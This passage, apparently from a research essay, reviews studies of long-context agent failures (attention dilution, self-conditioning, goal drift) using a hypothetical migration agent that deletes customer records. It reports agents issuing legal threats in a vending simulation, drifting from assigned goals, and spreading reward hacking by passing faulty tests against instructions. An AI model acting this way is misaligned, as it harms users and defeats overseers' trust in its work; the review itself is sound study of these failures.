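With *d* = 8, the top of the fraction is about 2,981. The relevant token gets 75% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 3% in a context of 100,000. Its score is the same in both cases, but a hundred times as many other tokens share the weight. This loss of weight is called attention dilution. To keep 75% of the weight in the longer context, the token would need a lead of 12.6 points.

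The instruction in the migration has about twenty tokens. If each scored 8 and every other token scored 0, the instruction would get 26% of the attention weight in a context of 170,000 tokens. If the company had repeated it every fifty steps, the seven copies together would get 71%.

This toy model leaves out much of how real agents work. A real network has dozens of layers with many heads in each, and one head that specialises in finding instructions might be enough to pick up the relevant one. Training can widen the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, and some designs sharpen the scores as the context grows. Others use sparse attention, in which a head considers only a selected part of the context. Far fewer tokens then share the weight, but an instruction outside the selection gets none. The agent may also have copied the instruction forward, for example by writing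 "leave the customer table alone" in a plan at step 300. So a weight of 3% doesn't mean a 3% chance of obeying, and the formula can't give a failure rate. It shows only that an instruction gets less weight as the text grows, unless something compensates.

### Position, interference and lost text

People often lump dilution together with three other limits that produce similar failures.

A position effect is a change in a model's accuracy that depends on where the relevant text is in the context. In the classic test, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues asked models questions and varied the position of the document containing the answer among other documents. Accuracy was lowest when that document was in the middle and improved towards either end, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). *Found in the Middle* (2024) traced the problem in Vicuna, a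 small open model, to its attention. Vicuna's answers were strongly biased towards whichever document came first, and correcting the attention weights for position helped it find documents in the middle.

The pattern wasn't the same everywhere. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally recalled facts near the end best. In long inputs, they often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the start. That would be bad for an agent, whose user usually gives the instructions at the start. All of these models are now old, though, and the curve may well look different for a model from 2026.

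Interference comes from text that resembles the relevant passage. Suppose that in a context of 1,000 tokens, the right token scores 8, ten look-alikes score 7, and the rest score 0. The look-alikes cut the right token's weight from 75% to 20%. Dilution would require about 12,000 tokens of ordinary text to have the same effect. In the migration, the look-alikes might be instructions that allow the agent to delete customer records from a test database.

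Truncation or a summary may also have removed the instruction from the context. The model then can't attend to it, and improving its attention wouldn't help.

### Finding a fact and using it

Many long-context tests check only whether a model can find a passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that can find the facts can also use them. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

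With essays as filler, the open model Llama-3.1-8B perfectly recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, about as well as it did without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces as filler, a model had to add 46 to a number that the problem gave indirectly as 100. It worked out the number, but three lines later it wrote that it didn't have the value.

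Du and colleagues then masked the filler, so that its tokens still took up positions in the text but got no attention weight. The softmax therefore ran over the same tokens as in the short problem. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. For Mistral-7B, another open model, it fell from 66% to 32%. Dilution can't be the cause, because *n* in the formula hasn't changed. Only the distance between the facts and the question has changed, so this is a position effect. Du and colleagues connect it with a bias towards certain positions that models learn in training.

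In another variant, the spaces came before the facts, so the facts and the question stayed next to each other. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% at 30,000 spaces. Dilution could explain this drop, because the spaces could draw attention weight away from the facts even though the distance was constant. The "length alone" in the paper's title therefore probably covers at least two mechanisms.

The commercial models in the study mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points and Gemini gained 6. Claude's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, however, dropped to about 15%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so Claude may have failed to answer in the expected form rather than reasoned badly.

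Du and colleagues shortened the context by having the model recite the relevant facts, then answer from a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. When the original context was about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. An agent could do something similar before running a risky command, if it can tell which of its instructions are relevant.

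### A ledger of 400 steps

An agent also has to carry information through hundreds of its own steps, which single questions don't test. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a 400-step task in which every step is easy by itself. The model receives the rules of a ledger once, at the start. Each later message contains one record with a four-character code, two integers and a random token. The model must answer with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, the model must flag the record as a duplicate instead of processing it. Serval planted repeats 5, 40, 150 and 300 steps after the original. The model's own answers stayed in the context, right or wrong, and the context always fit in the window.

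Serval scored three components separately: recognising duplicates, processing the current record (the code and the sum) and keeping the counter. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, run at temperature zero with reasoning mode off. It worked through 20 randomly generated ledgers (seeds) on each of two machines.

Recognition of duplicates got worse late in the task. On the first machine, the hazard rate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, and the result on the second machine was almost the same. The counter had no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in processing the current record stayed at around 0.4% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling.

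The design causes part of the rise, because a repeat at distance 300 can't occur before step 300. At distances of 5 and 40, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it got no worse at short distances as the run went on. After step 200, it missed 20 of 80 repeats at distance 150 but only 8 of 80 at distance 300. The codes 300 steps back were in the first quarter of the ledger, so this may reflect the known tendency of models to recall early text better than text in the middle, though Serval's design can't confirm that.

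The other late errors were false alarms, in which the model took a new code for an old one. It did this once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Interference would produce this pattern as similar codes accumulate, but Serval says only that the errors are compatible with interference, because elapsed time, context length and the number of codes all grow together. Earlier mistakes in the context don't seem to fully explain the errors. The hazard also rose when Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, though there were just five late errors per machine. Sinha and colleagues also saw some decline with an error-free history.

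Serval then inserted irrelevant text, a mix of operational prose and made-up codes, before each record. The counter now failed in all 20 seeds on both machines. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Errors in processing the current record were no more common than before.

Dilution is a poor explanation for the broken counter. Serval added the block only to the current message and kept it out of the history, so at step 100 it made the typical prompt just 14% longer. Without the block, the counter stayed correct to step 400, when the context was much longer than the step-100 prompt with the block. Serval raises the possibility that the block disturbs the layout of the prompt. The model may have been keeping count just by continuing the pattern of its previous lines, and the block separated those lines from the next one.

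Useful text caused the same kind of failure. When Serval listed the codes seen so far before each record, duplicate errors fell to about a quarter on one machine, but the counter failed in every seed. The counter's first error typically came at step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block. A list in the same form, but with codes that never occur in the ledger, made the counter fail about as early and as often.

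To see what the model relied on when counting, Serval added 10 to one of the model's own counts around step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 seeds. When a line giving the last valid count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20.

The final experiment used the irrelevant block again, this time with different reminders, over 200 steps.

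| Text before each record | Seeds with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Block and the exact count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Block, and the exact count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The neutral text did not help, so the reminder's length can't be what prevented the errors. A single reminder gave mixed results. Of the 15 seeds that received one, 5 never recovered, 4 recovered and later relapsed, and 4 stayed correct to the end. (One more recovered only briefly, and one made its first error too late to tell.)

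Reminders can also increase errors. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, all eight seeds on one machine made a duplicate error within the first 25 steps, and none did without the repetition. Eight seeds is a small sample, but the effect was large. A company that pastes its entire policy into every message may do worse than one that repeats only the relevant sentence.

It's hard to know how far these results apply to the migration. Serval tested one family of small models on one artificial task, and larger models in the family did better. Past step 173, the 32-billion-parameter version had a duplicate-recognition hazard about 28 times lower than the 8-billion one. The reminder came from a program that always had the right count. Few real systems have such a program for information that keeps changing. A fixed instruction is easier to supply, because any program can repeat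 it word for word. But Serval measured memory for codes and numbers, not for goals, and a model that loses count may still retain an instruction not to delete something.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents in a long business simulation collapse when their context fills up. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each task is simple, but most runs use about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes and look them up.

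Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one human who tried the task, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs. In its shortest run, it decided to close the business and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second.

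On average, every model stopped selling before the simulation ended. If a growing context were the cause, sales should stop while the context window is filling. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token window filled. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, and o3-mini for 34. Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. The correlation between the two days across the nine models was 0.167.

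This is reasonable evidence that a growing context isn't the only cause, although averages over five runs can hide large differences between runs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of lost text. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the window filled and truncation began, three of them within a week, and some of those agents may have lost a fact they needed.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the size of GPT-4o mini's context window, and the model did worse with more history. Dilution and interference would explain that, whereas if lost text were the cause, a larger window should have helped. The result is only a hint, because each setting had just five runs and the runs varied so much.

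In the logs, failures typically began when an agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, tried to stock the machine that morning before the goods had come, and got an error. A person would have waited or checked again later, but the agents tried to solve an imaginary problem and rarely recovered. The email was usually only a few days old, in a context window that could hold weeks of history, so dilution and distance probably had little to do with the first mistake. It looks more like poor judgement, after which the agent's own alarmed messages filled the context.

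The best recent models no longer collapse like this. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the software trims the context at 69,000 tokens, so old text still disappears. The top models still use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, so part of the improvement may come from restating information rather than better attention.

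Even that is far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the main reason. Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) connects an earlier drop, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's decision to remove some training in business skills.

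新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It recognised the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it, which does not suggest a failure of memory. It lost money by bargaining weakly and placing orders too small for wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, warns that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and these cases support that warning.

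### What this explanation predicts

If limited attention caused the deletion at step 340, the failure should depend on how much text is in the context and where the instruction appears in it. Removing 100,000 tokens of old search results, while leaving the instruction in place, should make the deletion less likely. If the agent instead has the wrong goal or doesn't know how the database works, removing those tokens should make little difference.

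Dilution can at most remove all of an instruction's influence, and the model then behaves as if nobody had given the instruction. The deletion should therefore be no more likely in a very long context than in an otherwise identical one without the sentence about customer records. A higher rate would need another cause, such as interference from an instruction that permits deletions elsewhere.

Retrying from the same point should not help much, unless the deletion is still an unlikely draw. Attention weights are not sampled randomly, so every retry starts with the same weakened instruction. At temperature zero, the failure can repeat exactly. Two conditions in Serval's final experiment used identical prompts up to the first counter error, and that error came at the same step in all 15 seeds that had one. Failures from a wrong goal would also repeat at temperature zero, so repetition is evidence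 against an unlucky draw but does not distinguish limited attention from a wrong goal.

If limited attention is the cause, repeating the instruction just before the critical step should reduce the failure. The reminder wouldn't help an agent that doesn't know deleting the address table also deletes the customers. It separates limited attention from a wrong goal less clearly, because it may also put more pressure on an agent that had seen the instruction and overridden it. But if the agent deletes the records even when the instruction is in the last line before its command, neither dilution nor distance explains the failure well.

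## Mistakes and goals picked up from the agent's own history

By step 340, most of the context is a record of the agent's own actions. If the agent has spent the last hundred steps deleting temporary tables, another deletion is a natural continuation, even when the sentence about customer records is directly above the next command.

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier mistakes in the context. To test for it, a researcher compares two histories of the same length, one with the mistakes and one with corrections in their place. The model self-conditions if

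$$P(\text{error at step } t \mid \text{history with mistakes}) > P(\text{error at step } t \mid \text{corrected history})$$

Sampling randomness can't explain such a gap, because the sampler works the same way in both cases and only the probabilities differ. Dilution can't explain it either, because the instruction shares the context with the same amount of text. Both can still contribute, since an unlucky draw may put the first mistake into the context and a longer run leaves room for more mistakes. In that case, a retry from before the first mistake should usually succeed, while a retry from after several mistakes should often fail again.

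Self-conditioning, in which the model makes new mistakes more often, is different from carrying a wrong value forward. When Serval added 10 to a model's count, the later counts were wrong because each built on the one before.

### A running sum with a rewritten history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and only had to add its value to a running total and report the total. If the first two words were "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals were 88 and 57.

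The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest change to the total is right, even if the total was already wrong. If the model has reported 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, an answer of 70 counts as a correct turn, so one mistake doesn't automatically lower turn accuracy for the rest of the run.

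The main test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up words or add two numbers, so the errors came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

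The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves, using answers in the usual format with a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed near perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose.

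This is strong evidence that self-conditioning exists, because the histories differed only in whether the answers were right. The cause is less certain. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt also causes self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum. If so, better prediction of text could make the problem worse. The model also didn't have to make the mistakes itself, since the effect appeared when researchers wrote them where its answers normally go.

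Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible reason they give is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less for the model to imitate. The reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models presumably worked out the total again from the words. A migration agent could similarly query the database instead of trusting its own log.

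The Gemma3 models still got worse as the researchers injected more errors, even when prompted to work step by step with that working kept in the history. Asking the models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from these checks and often made mistakes while doing them.

Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, but a running sum is unusual because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A migration agent shown only its most recent turns would lose its instructions unless the software kept them separately.

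Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work. They read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA (research with tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they count runs in which the agent kept repeating a mistake until it failed, and an agent that lacked the necessary skill would do that too.

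### Conversations that do not recover

In real work, a model often has to start before the user has said everything they want. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

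Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since models that received the pieces as a list in a single message kept about 95% of their full-instruction score.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and divided the loss in performance into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves when things go well. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart.

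Splitting the score into aptitude and unreliability shows whether the same instructions fail every time, which an average score does not. On pass-or-fail tasks, a model that fails three runs in ten on every instruction has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that always fails on the same three instructions in ten has an average aptitude of 70 and an unreliability of 0. The tested models behaved more like the first, so a lack of ability did not cause most of the loss.

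The temperature test suggests that most of the unreliability in multi-turn conversations remains without random sampling. With the whole instruction in one message, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations where the simulated user also ran at temperature zero, the same change cut it only from 35.8 to 29.7. Laban and colleagues explain that a difference of one token early on can send the conversation in another direction. Sampling can produce that difference, but so can rounding, even at temperature zero.

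After that first difference, the models' behavior is closer to self-conditioning. They tended to propose a full solution too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then relied on it even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. Their long answers made this worse because they made it harder to tell the user's requirements from the model's own assumptions.

The researchers also tried repeating the user's information, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

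| How the model receives the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per message, each time with all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The final message in the fourth row contains the same information as the list in the second. The main difference is the conversation before it, which still lowers GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. Forgetting the user's requirements can't easily explain this drop, since the latest message contains all of them. The final message recovers the other 17.5 points, which may be partly because it makes the requirements easier to access and partly because it gives the model another attempt.

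Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the role of the model's own replies more directly. Using five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, they replayed finished conversations from the same kind of experiment at temperature zero, but replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the final score rose by an average of 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller set, the score rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so the content of the replies mattered and shortening the context made no visible difference.

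The gain is small on average, perhaps because earlier replies also contain useful work. Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates how often a particular reply caused the worse result, because each conversation had about six replies to try and any small edit can change a model's output. For the pass-or-fail tasks, they had also selected only failures, so any change in the result had to be an improvement.

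Reasoning did not protect models here as it had in the running sum. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models that Laban and colleagues tested. Their answers were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. A model could always work out the running sum from the words it had received, but these conversations began without the necessary facts, so a guess could be sensible when the model made it. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what the user intends and what the model understands. That may well explain the first wrong guess, but the model still has to drop that guess once it has the facts.

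### Goal drift and how to measure it

Goal drift is movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned goal during a run. For example, an agent may start by following its instructions and end by competently doing something else, which is harder to interpret than a plain mistake such as a wrong sum. The definition covers only behaviour, so the agent may have adopted another goal, be copying its earlier actions, or have lost track of what it should do.

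*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) measured drift in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and can buy and sell. The researchers divided the stocks into a profitable, high-emission group and a less profitable, low-emission group, so every purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other.

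Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal. The score for drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}}$$

where the baseline is a run without any pressure to deviate. If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score, for drift through inaction, compares how much of the final portfolio still consists of stocks that the agent should have sold.

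In one test, the agent received 30 quarters of news and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch. With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 reached drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift in every case. Some of the drift under the first prompt may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager might well give weight to an email about environmental damage.

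In a harder test, the agent first pursued profits as a means to its final goal of low emissions, and was then meant to switch to that goal. By then, its context contained up to 64 quarters of buying the wrong kind of stock for low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift through action in 240 simulations, but its score for drift through inaction reached 0.72 in the hardest version, which had 64 quarters and added pressure.

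Further tests by Arike and colleagues help identify the cause of the drift. In one, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the instruction explains little of it. In another, they kept the portfolio from the profit phase but cleared the context. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase, so a more complicated portfolio wasn't the cause. Together, these results suggest that the content of the history causes the drift.

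The third test replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, and drift increased with the number of strings. Arike and colleagues see this as a sign that models match the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score can also mislead in this test, because an agent that copies the random strings can't use its trading tools and so gets a high score without pursuing any other goal.

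### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Newer models did much better under the same kind of pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the portfolio at each step, which lets an agent return to zero if it corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

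Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in other stocks, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. An agent that keeps everything in cash scores 0.5, although it hasn't moved towards the other goal.

Menon and colleagues assigned models the goal of profit and put them under pressure for 30 steps. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash now generally drifted further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

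A low drift score in a model's own run is therefore partly due to its correct early actions, which give it a good example to follow. Removing that example exposes a weakness that the ordinary test can't detect. But the takeover experiment used a single run by GPT-4o mini, so a different bad history might have affected the models differently.

In another experiment, the same model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers changed its original instructions to call for low emissions. No later message mentioned the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the thinking version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models generally switched. The models that failed followed the pattern of their own earlier actions instead of the written instruction at the top of the context. It's hard to say whether they failed to detect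 the new instruction or detected it and continued as before.

Some of the inherited drift came from misunderstanding the prompt. Agents often stated the right goal and invested new money correctly, but held on to the old stocks. Menon and colleagues therefore compared a prompt that explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5 mini drifted under the vaguer prompt but consistently recovered under the explicit one. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

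Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to go by medical need instead. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues think recovery may have been easier because the task was simpler, essentially sorting a queue. The models' own preferences about how to treat patients could also have affected the scores, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the simpler task.

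### Whether drift keeps growing

If every mistake made the next one more likely without limit, long runs would be hopeless. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that drift levels off instead. They compared a model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour that stays on goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

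$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \ln \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

where $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution at turn *t* and $p_t$ is the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree completely.

The researchers tested three open models in two settings. In one, the model had to rewrite a passage in three formal bullet points while the user kept asking for a more casual style. In the other, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not climb steadily. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by between 6% and 12%. The replies' average rating for consistency with the goal, which another model scored from 1 to 5, also rose from about 2.8 to 3.4.

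Dongre and colleagues describe the levelling off as a balance between forces that push the model away from its goal and forces that pull it back. To estimate where the balance lies, they fit the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

and solve for the point of no change, $-a/b$. A negative *b* is supposed to show a restoring force. But divergences that merely vary at random around a fixed average would also give a negative *b*, of about −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the fitted value for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was −1.05. That is what one would expect if each turn's divergence had nothing to do with the last, so it shows no build-up of drift, but no restoring force either.

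The fits with reminders are even less convincing. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the estimated balance point rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the fitted *b* was −2.44. Taken literally, that value means a deviation of 1 above the balance point would become 1.44 below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the turn after that, so the model would never settle there. The direct measurements are better evidence that reminders help. All of these results come from conversations of about ten turns, which are too short to show what happens after 300.

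Levelling off is also compatible with self-conditioning. Suppose the error rate at the next step is $q_0 + cf$, where $q_0$ is the rate with a clean history, *f* is the fraction of earlier steps that were wrong and *c* is the strength of the effect. If *c* is below 1 and the rate stays within bounds, the fraction of errors settles at

$$f = \frac{q_0}{1-c}$$

With a clean-history error rate of 2%, a *c* of 0.5 leads to 4% errors in the long run, and a *c* of 0.9 leads to 20%. (These values are invented.) The error rate levels off in both cases, but an agent that gets one step in five wrong is unlikely to finish a migration safely.

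### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also follow examples that come from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. Writing code that passed the faulty test anyway counted as cheating, a form of reward hacking.

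When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The record may act as permission, by showing that the system accepts cheating, or it may supply a method that the agent would not have thought of. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated, although they had no example to copy. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. These results support the permission explanation. But copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line stated that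 an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. The example therefore seems to matter even when the record shows disapproval.

Agents copied a cheat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). This agrees with the takeover experiments in the trading simulation and suggests that "self-conditioning" may be too narrow a name. Models follow examples in their context, and in a long run by a single agent, most of those examples are its own.

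To test whether cheating carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the carry-over depended on keeping the conversation.

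### Whether copied behaviour counts as a goal

Arike and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a system as having goals is useful when doing so predicts its behaviour. By that standard, some drifted agents have a new goal. The agents that cheated on more than one programming problem had to find new code for the same purpose, because a cheat for one problem doesn't work on the next. In the trading simulation, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state a different goal when the researchers asked. When GPT-4o mini was supposed to switch from profits to low emissions under pressure, it still gave profit as all or part of its goal in a large majority of runs. The harm to a customer who loses records because of such an agent may be the same whether the goal came from training or from the last hundred steps.

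There are also good reasons not to call it a goal. The behaviour largely disappears without the history, as it did with Vaid's fresh agents and in the trading runs with an emptied context. Models also pick up patterns that serve no purpose, such as wrong sums and random strings. And an agent that buys the right stocks with new money while keeping the wrong ones it already owns isn't consistently pursuing either goal. Even the agents that cheated repeatedly may have wanted to complete the task all along and changed only their belief about what the rules allowed.

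Imitation or confusion seems to explain the results for sums and portfolios better than a new goal does. The cheating looks more goal-directed because the agents adapted it to a new problem, but a changed belief about whether cheating was allowed would also explain that. A better test would be one where imitation and the supposed goal lead to different actions. Suppose a trading agent has drifted from pursuing profits to pursuing low emissions by repeatedly investing in one solar company. The researchers could offer it a cheaper investment, of a kind absent from its history, that reduces emissions much more. An agent with the new goal should switch to it, while one that is copying itself should keep investing in the solar company. None of these experiments made that comparison.

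If the agent in the migration deletes customer records because its history is full of deletions, restarting it with the same instructions and a clean history should make the deletion much less likely. A goal from training would remain after the restart. Both causes can contribute, because training affects how readily a model follows a bad example. Nothing in the shared record explains why Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test when most GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated.

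## Wrong goals and unclear instructions

A migration agent may still delete the customer records if it is restarted with a clean history and has a warning against this in the last line of its prompt. Training may have taught it to prioritize something else, or the warning may be ambiguous enough to be read as allowing the deletion.

### Misspecified rewards, mislearned goals and ambiguous instructions

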